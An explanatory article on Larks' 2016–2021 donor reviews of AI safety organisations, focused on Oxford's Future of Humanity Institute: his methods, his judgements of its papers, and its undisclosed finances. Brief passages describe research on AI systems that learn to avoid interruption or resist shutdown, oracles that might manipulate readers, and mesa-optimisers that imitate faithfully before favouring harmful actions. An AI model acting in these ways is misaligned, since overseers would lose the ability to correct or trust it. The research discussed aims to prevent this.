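# Larks' reviews of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2016–2021

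## FHI, Larks and how the reviews were made

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. Administratively it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its research covered much more than philosophy. Its central subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and advanced artificial intelligence was one of the risks it worked on most.

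The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists four core areas. Technical AI safety was research on how to keep AI systems under control. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, explored how an overseer could repeatedly interrupt certain learning systems without the systems learning from the interruptions. AI strategy covered policy, international politics and questions such as how openly AI developers should share their work. For biotechnology safety, FHI had just hired its first international policy specialist, Piers Millett, a former acting head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. Macrostrategy covered much of the rest, from the ethics of the far future to the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations). The institute had grown by a third that year, to around 24 people, including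 research associates and support staff.

FHI's work on AI governance also grew. In 2016 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Carrick Flynn of FHI set up a research group on the global politics of AI, with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Dafoe later led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was part of FHI until it became independent in 2021. FHI also ran a Research Scholars Programme, which let people do research at the institute for a time.

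Larks is the forum name of a writer with a background in institutional investment. Every December from 2016 to 2021, he published a long review of organisations working on AI safety, for donors who had already chosen that cause and were deciding whom to fund. The reviews appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. From 2018, Larks also cross-posted them to a related forum, LessWrong. He likened his work to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's research on companies for investors. When he began, he knew of people who had evaluated individual organisations, but of nobody who had compared them.

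Larks sent the draft of the first edition to six organisations and parts of the last to at least 22. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a reader of the fifth edition wrote of being deeply impressed by the volume of the work. Some old web addresses for the early editions carry the wrong year, with "2017" marking the 2016 review and "2018" the 2017 one.

### From a year's papers to a donation

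Each review covered the previous December to November, because Larks published before all of the current December's papers were out. For example, a paper led by FHI's Owain Evans, on inferring people's preferences from their ignorant and inconsistent behaviour, came out in December 2015 and counted towards 2016.

Larks read the papers and wrote a paragraph on most of those he thought relevant, explaining the idea and saying whether it had persuaded him. Of his two models, GiveWell can count extra years of life and an analyst can count profits, but nobody can directly measure how far a theorem lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so he relied on judgement. He asked how much a paper added to the understanding of a problem and how likely it was that someone else would have done the research anyway, which he called its replaceability. From 2018 on, he told readers that he generally had not checked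 the proofs and took the results of simulations on trust.

Most of the papers had several authors, often at different institutions, so Larks needed a rule for assigning credit. He leaned towards the first author, who in most fields does most of the work. Where an author had two affiliations, he preferred the existential risk organisation to the university. The rule mattered for FHI because it collaborated so much. Among its 2016 results, FHI counted a paper in which its research associate Jan Leike and two colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley solved an old problem in game theory. Larks listed that paper under MIRI, the group with which he most often compared FHI, and gave MIRI partial credit because Leike had been at the Australian National University. FHI's annual review also mentions a forthcoming survey of AI experts' predictions, by two FHI research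 associates and a co-author. When it appeared in 2017, Larks treated it as the main achievement of AI Impacts, a small forecasting group. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a donor who read only Larks' list for FHI would have seen fewer results than FHI would have claimed.

Larks then compared an organisation's output with its budget to get a rough sense of its average cost-effectiveness. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, for instance, came out very well in 2017 because it had produced so much on roughly $117,000. But donors want to know what the next pound would buy, which can be a good deal less than the average if an organisation already has all the money it can use. Larks treated the average as a starting point and looked for reasons why the next donation might do better or worse.

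One such reason was a full bank account. In 2018 he began to estimate runway, which is how long an organisation can run on its reserves. From 2019 the formula was:

runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's budget

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had about $4.65 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2019 and planned to spend about $2.15 million in 2020, so its runway was 2.2 years. The 2018 version of this calculation divided instead by next year's budget less any annual funding already committed, which gave a longer runway to organisations with such funding. Larks used the calculation to gauge urgency, but called it naive and its results only suggestive.

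In Larks' view, charities like to have reserves because a charity is expensive to rebuild if it closes between grants. Donors may be less keen because money in the bank is not paying for research, and an organisation with years of cash no longer has to convince anyone that it deserves more. In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves were plenty, and from 2019 he accepted about 18 months. No edition of his review estimates how long FHI's reserves would last, as FHI never supplied the figures.

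Larks emailed organisations a few simple questions about what he could not find in public. By 2020 these included whether anyone significant had joined or left, and he remarked that organisations were far more willing to talk about arrivals than departures. In 2021 he also asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded.

Larks ended every review with his own choice of where to give, written in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that FHI becomes SUV. Applying the cipher again restores the original text. Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing his, and rot13 kept them from reading his choice by accident while letting anyone who wanted to see it decode it easily.

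### What these choices meant for FHI

Larks judged organisations by what they had already produced. His model was how companies raise money, first from people who know the founders and later from strangers, once there is a record to check. He knew that many funders in the field instead looked for a brilliant individual to back. He saw merit in that but worried that it over-funded good talkers and the funders' own friends. His approach suited FHI, which was eleven years old when the first review came out and had a large staff by the standards of the field, so an outsider had plenty of work to assess. But a good record is weaker evidence on whether an institute of that size could do much with another small donation.

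The reviews counted papers and mostly left out everything else, which put FHI at a disadvantage because it did much besides publish. FHI reported that in 2016 its researchers met DeepMind's every week and held joint seminars every month. FHI and MIRI also hosted a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley that brought in over fifty people from 25 institutions. FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, whose report cited that evidence and a related written submission when it recommended a standing commission on AI. In January 2017 the government announced that it would create one.

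Larks gave two reasons for the choice. The first is that papers are much easier to measure, while it is hard to say who deserves credit when a cause becomes more popular. That seems right. In the parliamentary episode, the citation shows that the committee took note of Cotton-Barratt, but not that it would have left out the recommendation without him. The second reason depends on a theory of politics. Larks held that governments follow expert opinion on technical subjects, so AI researchers are the people to persuade, and that an early push for regulation would set those researchers against the idea of safety. He thought policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. Giving evidence to a select committee is very different from running a public campaign, but he was wary of direct lobbying as well. A donor who disagreed with him about politics would have had reason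 to rate FHI higher than he did.

He also worked mainly from public information. He argued that relying on inside information favours whoever one happens to know, and that readers can check public facts for themselves. But he missed things, because much of the field's discussion took place in private online documents that he could not open. He gave the example of a piece by Eric Drexler, an FHI researcher. He told readers that "all I can supply is exterior scooping" and that they should look elsewhere for the inside story.

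How much an outsider could learn about an organisation depended on what it published. In the 2016 edition, Larks said donors should get a short document every year, preferably in early December. It would cover the organisation's main goals for the coming year, how far it had met the last ones, its headcount, and a simple table of income and spending for three years with a projection for the next. The Future of Humanity Institute's own review of that year is informative about people and projects and reports £1.4 million in newly pledged funding, but it gives no figures for spending, reserves or the next year's budget. It also came too late for that season's donors, since it mentions the government's announcement of January 2017.

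Lastly, the reviews were about AI. Larks said so in every edition, and in five of the six he named FHI among the organisations whose other work he was leaving out or covering only briefly. The exception was 2017, when FHI had asked him not to include it in the analysis. FHI's other work got a sentence or two. In 2020 and 2021 he wrote that its papers on biological risk were surely very good and important, but that he had not read them. He was candid about this, but leaving out that work skews the comparison of output with budget. When Larks compared FHI with MIRI in 2016, he used FHI's whole spending, though biotechnology safety and much of macrostrategy had little to do with AI. A year later, he estimated what share of the budget of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge went on AI. He never made that adjustment for FHI, so his figures made its AI research look more expensive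 than it was.

### Declared interests and drafts

Larks had ties to several of the organisations he reviewed. He listed these ties at the end of each edition until 2021, when he moved the main warning to the front. He also sent organisations a draft of what he had written about them.

| Edition | Draft sent to FHI | Declared interests that touch FHI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes, the whole review | Once applied for a job at FHI; friends at "many" of the organisations |
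| 2017 | No | Once applied for a job at FHI; friends there |
| 2018 | Yes, its own section | Had applied for a job at FHI; friends there |
| 2019 | Yes, its own section | None specific to FHI |
| 2020 | Yes, its own section | None specific to FHI |
| 2021 | Yes, its own section | Possible conflict with every organisation |

FHI therefore had the chance to correct five of the six editions, but may not have used it. In each of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, Larks reported that he had sent FHI a draft and that FHI had not answered his emails about donations.

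Larks left the job application and the friendships off the list after 2018 and did not explain why. It is hard to say which way they would have biased him, because his ties to MIRI, FHI's usual rival, were at least as close. He had been a summer fellow there in its early days, which he disclosed in every edition from 2016 to 2020.

He had been strict with other people about this. In the first edition he complained that the disclosures in a review of MIRI by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, were painful to read, and wrote that analysts should not normally share a house with the people they assess, or date their coworkers. In 2021 he recalled those demanding standards and admitted that he now had many conflicts himself, some of which another ethical constraint kept him from disclosing. He said readers should assume that he might have a conflict with any organisation in the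 review. This was honest, but much less useful than the older lists, because a warning that applies equally to every organisation doesn't help readers adjust for bias. In 2017 he had named the one organisation in the review where he had no friends, and suggested that readers worried about bias give it extra weight.

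## What Larks thought of FHI's research papers

Larks liked FHI's technical papers best. From 2018 to 2021 he called five FHI papers excellent. Four were technical, the fifth was an economic model of growth and extinction risk, and none was about policy. But he was not an AI expert, and in 2020 he said he thought technical papers were much more valuable than papers argued in words, but much harder for him to judge. His praise for FHI's technical work was therefore based partly on trust, as he acknowledged in places.

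### Interruption and preferences

A system that learns from reward may learn to avoid situations in which its operators stop it, if being stopped reduces its reward. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong had two papers on how to interrupt a system without teaching it to avoid interruption, including the one he wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Larks thought the work might provide more time, though someone would eventually have to solve the harder problem of giving an AI the right goals.

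The scope of the interruptibility papers puzzled Larks. He had understood Armstrong's aim as making an AI indifferent to its off switch, but these papers seemed to deal only with interruptions during training, and would not keep a system from predicting a shutdown or trying to prevent one. He trusted that the direction made sense, and still put interruptibility among the year's five most valuable pieces of work, partly because he highly valued collaborations with leading AI researchers such as Orseau.

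Two years later Larks saw some results. Armstrong and a co-author designed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Theirs earns reward only when a program checks its answer and deletes it before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing from manipulating its readers. Larks thought this clever but noted that it works only for questions whose answers are easy to check, and only if the oracle cannot manipulate the checking program.

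He also followed FHI's work on how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people act roughly rationally and looks for the goals that best explain their choices. Owain Evans and his co-authors had tried to allow for ignorance and inconsistency, and Larks considered their work among the best he had seen on the subject. But he saw a gap in it, because someone who smokes may enjoy smoking and plan well, or may want to quit and plan badly, and the behaviour alone fits both accounts.

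Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's behaviour is not enough to work out what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is all the rationality and irrationality that turns wants into actions. Behaviour is then p(R). They assume that the machine already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help. For any R, the same behaviour could come from a planner that ignores R and always outputs those actions. So every R is possible, and a machine that acts on its best guess may do at least half as badly as it possibly could.

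Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that the shortest ones are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person wants only to do precisely what they do, and is perfectly rational. In a third, the person wants the exact opposite and is perfectly irrational. Each of these takes hardly more code than a description of the behaviour itself, while a sensible account of someone's wants and weaknesses takes more. The sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length in which all the wants are reversed. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation short.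 They concluded that a machine needs some assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation.

Larks called the basic point quite trivial, but said he had not appreciated how much trouble it caused for inverse reinforcement learning. He thought the result on simplicity mattered more, and judged the whole paper excellent. He also questioned whether the problem could be solved by assuming that people tell the truth about what they want, since speaking is an action too and raises the same difficulty.

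In 2019 he gave the same grade to a paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose researchers had some success at learning biases and goals together in simple simulated worlds. They assumed that people are close to rational, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had asked for, so the two papers are easier to reconcile than their headline claims suggest.

### Imitation and truthfulness

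Another approach is to copy people's actions rather than infer their goals. One early mistake can then take the system into situations that its human demonstrator never faced. Earlier formal guarantees assumed an environment that restarts, so that mistakes don't carry over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) dropped that assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

Their imitator starts with a large set of models of the demonstrator and keeps updating the probability of each. At every step it takes the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left to ask for help:

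probability of asking = 1 − the sum, over all actions, of the lowest probability that any leading model gives the action

Suppose two models remain. One gives a 70% probability to turning left and 30% to turning right, and the other gives 40% and 60%. The imitator then turns left with probability 40%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. As evidence comes in, the models agree more and the imitator asks less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper limit.

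They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Each run had 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client ever quit.

Larks called this paper excellent too, but had two doubts. Narrowing down the models might be very slow, and it was not clear to him that the true model would be among the most plausible at the start. The second doubt seems fair. Cohen and colleagues need the demonstrator's real policy to be in the initial set, and the cut-off they recommend for the leading models depends on how probable that policy was at the start, which programmers can only estimate.

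His main complaint was about presentation. The work was about mesa-optimisers, which are models that arise during training and pursue goals of their own. Such a model could predict the demonstrator faithfully for a long time and then favour a harmful action. Taking the minimum blocks that action as long as an accurate model is also under consideration and gives it a low probability. The connection to mesa-optimisers was clear from a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, but not from the paper, where the string "mesa" never appears. Larks suspected that peer reviewers were the reason and called it "a good example of the problems of academic research". The abstract mentions safety only in its last sentence, so a reader could easily take the paper for pure learning theory. Still, in 2017 Larks had urged MIRI to turn its forum posts into papers, because outsiders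 found the posts hard to evaluate.

He wrote less about *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which presents 817 questions, on subjects from health to law, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best language model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. That makes sense if models pick up falsehoods from the human writing they imitate. Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was a less promising fix than training them to do something other than imitate. They tested GPT-3 and models of similar age or older, so the scores don't show how truthful current systems are. Larks only explained how imitation leads to falsehoods and said he found it interesting that GPT-3 had also helped to grade the answers.

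Larks engaged more with *Truthful AI*, in which Evans and a larger group discussed how to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. He asked who would decide what is true. He wrote that technology platforms had suppressed claims about covid for contradicting official advice, when that advice was often wrong. He was not convinced that the proposal would end up very different from a dominant ideology censoring its rivals.

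### Governance and policy

Larks showed the same distrust of officials in his reviews of governance papers. He often said that a policy paper achieved its aim well, but marked it down because he didn't think the aim was worth much.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, warns policymakers about what criminals and other bad actors could do with the narrow AI systems of the time. Larks thought it was a good introduction to a wide range of threats, but it hardly touched existential risk, so he saw its main benefit as building credibility for later. He also gave it less weight because he doubted that politicians could do much for AI safety. He added that readers more worried about malicious use should rate it higher.

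Larks thought better of Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which sets out the field's questions for new researchers. Larks liked that it dealt with general AI as well as narrow systems, and compared it to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Larks considered the agenda potentially very valuable, but specifically to someone highly concerned about governance.

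*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise now to give away a share of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs almost nothing today, because such profits are unlikely, but would matter enormously if one company pulled far ahead. Larks was glad to see new ideas about governance but unenthusiastic about this one, mainly because it distributes wealth after AI has gone well and does little to prevent a catastrophe. He thought that encouraging AI companies to merge might do more. His objection does not depend on his view of politicians, since the clause is a voluntary commitment by companies.

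Despite his doubts, Larks praised some of FHI's papers. *Future Proof* (2021), by Toby Ord and colleagues, recommended ways for the British government to prepare for extreme risks, such as appointing a chief risk officer and keeping AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. Larks thought it was significantly better than many earlier policy pieces and more realistic about how change happens. He also admired a 2020 guide to writing the impact statements that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had begun to require. FHI's researchers had noticed that everyone submitting a paper would search for help, and wrote the guide for them to find. Its readers were AI researchers, whom Larks thought the field had to win over.

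### Strategy research and Alex Flint's reply

Strategy research deals with big-picture questions, such as how AI might develop and which problems matter most. Larks viewed it more favourably at first. In 2016 he reviewed Bostrom's paper on the advantages and drawbacks of open AI research, and thought it was valuable to have the points collected in one place, although much of it was obvious once read. By 2018 fewer such papers were changing his mind. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) considers whether some level of technology would destroy civilisation by default, and whether only something like global surveillance could prevent this. Larks found little new in it, given its author, and remarked that governments hardly needed encouragement to watch people.

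In 2020 Larks wrote that many strategy pieces added little, and suspected that people interested in AI safety would write some of them anyway. This view was unfavorable to FHI, since 17 of the 23 FHI papers he reviewed that year were about strategy, policy, forecasting or other non-technical subjects.

Alex Flint, who had helped Larks check the first edition, agreed with him in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. Flint wrote that good strategy research existed, but that it was rare to read any that really advanced understanding. A commenter disagreed, arguing that strategy research can give an overview of the field that is hard to get while exploring it. Flint replied that he considered such research important but extremely difficult to do well, and that he more often learned something from technical work. He named early pieces by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky,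 MIRI's founder, as examples of strategy writing that had been very useful.

Those examples make it harder to discount strategy papers as a group. If a few exceptional pieces provide most of the value, the average quality of an institute's work matters less than whether it can produce another exceptional piece, and FHI's director had done so before. But Flint was talking about early work, and Larks had to judge what came out each year.

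Flint disagreed more sharply about growing the field. Larks hoped for a "flywheel" in which interesting problems attract researchers, whose solutions bring prestige and attract more researchers. Flint thought this was completely wrong, because a larger field produces more noise and most people find it hard to do deep work with noise around them. Another commenter thought Flint was exaggerating, and mentioned someone at MIRI who hardly read other people's work.

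Flint used "deep work" to mean research that really advances our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He suspected that the papers in Larks' review varied hugely in depth, and he had no idea how to tell quickly which ones were deep. Even with years of hindsight, he found it very difficult to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had mattered. He thought Larks was right to rely on informed judgement instead of a simple metric, but the difficulty applies to every verdict here, including the favourable ones.

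### FHI against MIRI in 2016

Larks had faced a version of this problem in his first review, when he weighed FHI's research against MIRI's. MIRI studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners. *Logical Induction*, for example, used a kind of betting market to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody had yet proved or disproved.

Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful than that MIRI's would be, because FHI's addressed the problem more directly. He thought MIRI's programme could turn out to be unworkable if general AI arrived by another route, such as simply adding enough layers to a neural network. But he considered MIRI's work much harder to replace, and more vital if MIRI was right about the problem. He wrote that FHI's work was already hard to replace, but he believed that nobody else would do MIRI's if it stopped.

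Of the five pieces of work Larks rated most valuable that year, three were wholly or partly MIRI's and one was FHI's interruptibility work with DeepMind. MIRI had spent about $1.75 million and FHI about $1.4 million. He favoured giving to both, but somewhat more to MIRI.

The comparison depends on guesses about how likely the work is to be relevant, how much it matters if it is, and how likely someone else is to do it. Larks put no numbers on these guesses, so readers cannot check how he got from them to his conclusion. Later events showed that the risk he saw in MIRI's work was real. Large neural networks became the main route to capable AI, and in December 2020 MIRI announced that its main line of research since 2017 was not making much progress. This doesn't show that FHI's papers were useful.

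### Counting the papers

| Edition | Papers with their own paragraph under FHI | Of these, technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 2 |
| 2017 | 2 | 1 |
| 2018 | 9 | 4 |
| 2019 | 8 | 3 |
| 2020 | 23 | 6 |
| 2021 | 7 | 3 |

In 2016 Larks covered another five FHI papers in shared paragraphs, so eight is the fairer figure for that year. The 2017 count is low because FHI had asked to be left out. He still mentioned a paper on the Fermi paradox and one called *Trial without Error*, in which William Saunders and colleagues trained a program to recognise catastrophes and step in before a learning system caused one. Researchers seldom publish negative results, so he was most impressed by their conclusion that the method would not scale.

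Much of the drop from 23 paragraphs of reviews to 7 came from GovAI, which had left FHI and had its own entry in 2021, with eight paragraphs of reviews. Including those brings the total to 15. FHI was also under a hiring freeze, which may have reduced the number of papers it produced. But the count mostly depends on what Larks chose to cover and whom to credit.

The jump from 8 to 23 is just as poor a guide to output, because a count of Larks' paragraphs mostly measures how much he read and wrote up. In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of advanced AI, including about 360 formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by organisations working at least partly on safety. They found that these organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and that FHI's fell too. The number of FHI technical papers in Larks' reviews doubled over the same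 period, from three to six. Riedel and Deibel suspected that they had missed some recent papers, so their figure is also uncertain.

The database also has citation counts, which Larks quoted in his 2020 review. Riedel and Deibel split the credit for each paper equally among the organisations involved, and separated technical research from what they called meta safety, such as forecasting, governance and strategy. FHI had by far the most citations for meta safety. Larks described its citation count for technical safety as respectable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was second in that category and MIRI third.

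Riedel and Deibel warned strongly against reading much into the citation totals. Citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper, and papers on the edge of the subject can dominate the totals because they have a wider audience. A commenter pointed out that the database included many DeepMind papers on making today's systems robust but left out similar work from universities. Riedel agreed that most of those DeepMind papers should probably be removed, which would improve FHI's relative position in technical research. The comparison was also not a fully independent check on Larks, since Riedel had commented on Larks' drafts and Larks had given feedback on the database. Even so, FHI's clearest lead in the totals is in the kind of research that Larks had come to value least.

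## What Larks could learn about FHI's money and its university's restrictions

FHI's papers were public, so Larks could judge them even if FHI didn't answer his emails. Its finances were much harder to assess. In six editions he reported only one figure for FHI's annual spending, in the first. After that he had to rely on a grant from an outside funder, FHI's silence and, in 2021, news that Oxford had apparently banned it from fundraising.

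### The record from 2016 to 2021

FHI told Larks that it spent £1.1 million (about $1.38 million) in 2016. It couldn't give him the 2015 figure because of a staff absence. None of the organisations he asked to check that review told him they already had enough money. Larks decided to donate to MIRI and FHI, favouring MIRI, and to give a smaller amount to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI).

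In 2017 FHI asked Larks to leave it out of the analysis. He agreed not to comment on whether it was a good place to give, but said it would have been a strong candidate, depending on its funding situation. He was disappointed, because FHI had published an impressive amount that year. He didn't say why FHI had asked. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) also got a short entry, but Larks explained that CHAI had enough money for now. Readers couldn't tell whether the same was true of FHI. Letting organisations opt out also weakens a comparison, since those with something awkward to explain have the most reason to opt out, though nothing in the review suggests that this was FHI's motive.

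In 2018, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. That is almost $4.5 million a year, more than three times what FHI had spent in 2016. FHI was also moving to a larger office. Larks thought the write-up of the grant had too little detail to help other donors. FHI did not reply to his emails about donations, and he judged that it was short of talent more than money, though he noted problems with that way of putting it. He thought this weakened the case for donating, but that FHI could be a good place to work.

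In the 2019 edition, Larks wrote two sentences about FHI's finances. He said that FHI had not replied to his emails about donations and seemed "more limited by talent than by money", then linked to the donation page for anyone who still wanted to give. He didn't mention the grant, which had not yet ended, or offer any other evidence.

Most of the other organisations were much more open that year. The table shows what some of them told him, including Ought, a group studying how to break hard questions into parts that people can check.

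| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.0m | $6.8m | $9.35m | 1.4 years |
| CHAI | $2.0m | $2.15m | $4.65m | 2.2 years |
| Ought | $1.0m | $2.5m | $1.8m | 0.7 years |
| AI Impacts | $0.32m | $0.33m | $0.27m | 0.8 years |
| GCRI | $0.25m | $0.25m | $0.31m | 1.2 years |
| FHI | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

In 2020 Larks again reported no reply from FHI and again thought it was short of talent rather than money. On 26 December he added a note that FHI could not share the information he had asked for but would still appreciate donations. Its silence was therefore not necessarily a sign that it had all the money it wanted.

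Larks finally mentioned a university restriction in the 2021 edition. Oxford had apparently banned FHI from fundraising, and he wrote that FHI therefore could not share its finances. He guessed that its budget was relatively large, and understood that it had enough money to last until fundraising resumed, which FHI expected in the new year. He didn't know the exact reason for the ban, and said the lack of disclosure made it very difficult to assess FHI properly. FHI had also told him nothing about who had joined or left.

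Larks did not mention that the three-year grant from 2018 would have been near its end by then. FHI may have had other large grants, but a donor who remembered the 2018 edition had some reason to ask what would happen if fundraising did not resume on time.

### Raising money, disclosing it and spending it

A ban on fundraising stops an institute from asking for money, but not necessarily from accepting unsolicited gifts, and Larks still linked to FHI's donation page in 2021. If an institute can't disclose its finances, donors can still give but can't check whether it needs the money. A restriction on spending is the worst case for donors, because another gift may do nothing while the institute can't use the money it already has.

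Larks treated the bar on disclosure as a result of the ban on fundraising, but did not explain the connection. Perhaps telling a potential donor how much money is left counts as asking for more. The ban can't easily explain FHI's earlier silence, though, because FHI later said the freeze on its fundraising and hiring began only in 2020. It had asked to be left out in 2017 and had not replied in 2018 or 2019. Oxford also did not stop all its institutes from discussing money in those years. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which works on the philosophy of how to do the most good, told Larks in 2019 that it had spent £600,000 in the previous academic year and planned to spend £1.4 million in the current one. FHI itself had given him its spending in 2016.

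Larks said very little about whether FHI could spend the money it already had, and nothing about it in the passages on FHI's finances. The clearest hint is a passing mention of a "hiring freeze" in 2021, when he recommended a review of the Research Scholars Programme but warned that the review dated from before the pandemic and the freeze. He did not say who had imposed the freeze, how long it would last or what it meant for donations. It could matter more than the ban on fundraising, because a research institute uses its money mainly to employ researchers.

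A freeze of this kind also makes it hard to interpret Larks' remark about talent. An institute can have money and unfilled posts because it can't find good enough researchers or because its university won't let it hire, and outsiders can't always tell which. The new grant gave Larks a reasonable basis for his judgement in 2018. By December 2020, according to FHI's later account, the freeze had begun, so money and unfilled posts were much weaker evidence of a shortage of talent.

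The other hint is about the cost of hiring at Oxford. In 2018 Larks wrote that GPI apparently needed the money for a researcher's entire four- or five-year contract before it could hire them. At £80,000 a year, for example, a four-year contract would require £320,000 up front. When explaining where he was donating, he applied the rule to FHI as well, and said it significantly raised the effective cost of funding research there. This was probably the most useful thing he told donors about FHI's spending in any edition, but he wrote it in rot13, so only readers who decoded the passage would have seen it.

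In 2016 Larks had been more positive about universities, because he thought belonging to one might protect a charity against financial mismanagement. He gave FHI some credit because he knew it well and had not heard of any mismanagement in its eleven years. MIRI, by contrast, had suffered a major theft by a former employee in 2009, though it had apparently recovered the money. He acknowledged that a university's protection was imperfect, since Imperial College London had once misplaced $333,000 belonging to a charity it housed.

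Larks also warned that affiliation can raise problems of fungibility, because a gift for one purpose may just free up other money. If a donor gives an institute £50,000 and its university then cuts its own support by £50,000, the donor has in effect given the money to the university. How much this mattered for FHI depends on how much Oxford was contributing, and Larks gave no figure. He did not discuss whether a university might keep an institute's money safe and also make it hard to use.

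### Ways round university administration

Larks knew of organisations that existed partly because universities are slow or inflexible. One was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that buys services and staff time for university research groups. In 2019 he listed FHI among the groups it supported, along with CHAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He said that hiring engineers and assistants, for example, would be hard within a university.

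This was useful to FHI but made the cost of its research harder to measure. If BERI pays an assistant who works on an FHI project, the cost appears in BERI's accounts, while the paper appears on FHI's list. So even if FHI had given Larks its full budget, that might not have covered everything that went into its research. Larks also noticed that papers tended not to mention BERI's support on the front page, so he might have missed some that it had helped with.

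Donating through BERI was not easy for his readers either. After he published the 2018 edition, BERI asked him to remove its entry. He reluctantly did so, and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to donate. In 2019 BERI told him it was not seeking public support.

The Future of Humanity Foundation was set up more specifically for FHI. In 2020 and 2021, Larks described it as a special programme to give FHI infrastructure and support, with funding from the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects that help the effective altruism movement. It reminded him of BERI. His FHI entries contain nothing else about it, so a donor could not learn from them how much money it had or whether it could pay for things that Oxford would not let FHI buy.

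GovAI went further and left the university. According to Larks, it did so partly to let Allan Dafoe take a job at DeepMind and partly to gain more operational independence. The only possible drawback he saw was losing the university's prestige. He thought GovAI's work at FHI had been quite good and expected that to continue.

In its first year after leaving FHI, GovAI also told Larks that it had around $3.5 million in cash and expected this to last two or three years, or less if it grew faster. That implies spending of roughly $1.2 million to $1.75 million a year. FHI could not share anything in the same edition, which fits Larks' explanation that the university was the obstacle. The contrast also shows how much more donors could learn about GovAI after it left, although it was not actively seeking donations at the time.

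### Why Larks could not calculate FHI's runway

CHAI's figures for 2020 show what Larks could do with an organisation that answered him. It had $3,892,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend $2,200,000 in 2021:

$3,892,000 ÷ $2,200,000 ≈ 1.8 years

By then, Larks accepted about 18 months of runway as enough, which for CHAI would have taken $3.3 million. CHAI had almost $600,000 more than that, so it didn't urgently need money, but its runway was shorter than the 2.2 years it had in 2019.

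For FHI, the only figure Larks could put into the formula was the 2018 grant, which may have been only part of its funding. If FHI still had two-thirds of the grant to come at the end of 2018, about $8.9 million, and no other money, its runway would have been about three years on a budget of $3 million a year, or a year and a half on $6 million. Both are longer than the one year that Larks considered plenty in 2018, so he had some reason to think that FHI was not short of money. By 2020 the grant was too old to support even a rough estimate like this.

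Even complete figures might have misled Larks. GPI told him in 2019 that cash in hand and runway were not very meaningful for an institute at Oxford, because it had to fund all its employees for several years ahead. For example, an institute that spent $1 million a year and had $4 million in the bank, all of it set aside for existing contracts, would have a runway of four years by the formula, but it couldn't hire anyone new without another donation. If FHI was in that position, a long runway would have shown that its current staff were secure, but FHI could still have used more money.

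### Where Larks decided to give

After 2016 Larks gave mostly to other organisations. In 2017 he chose MIRI and GCRI, with a much smaller donation to AI Impacts. In 2018 he chose CHAI and GCRI, and also planned to reward individual researchers for useful work they had already done. He praised FHI's research as very high quality, but he thought CHAI had more room for funding and was put off by the cost of paying for whole contracts in advance. In 2019 he chose CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects that individual donors would struggle to find. He wrote that FHI had consistently produced some of the best research, but he was not convinced it had much need for more money.

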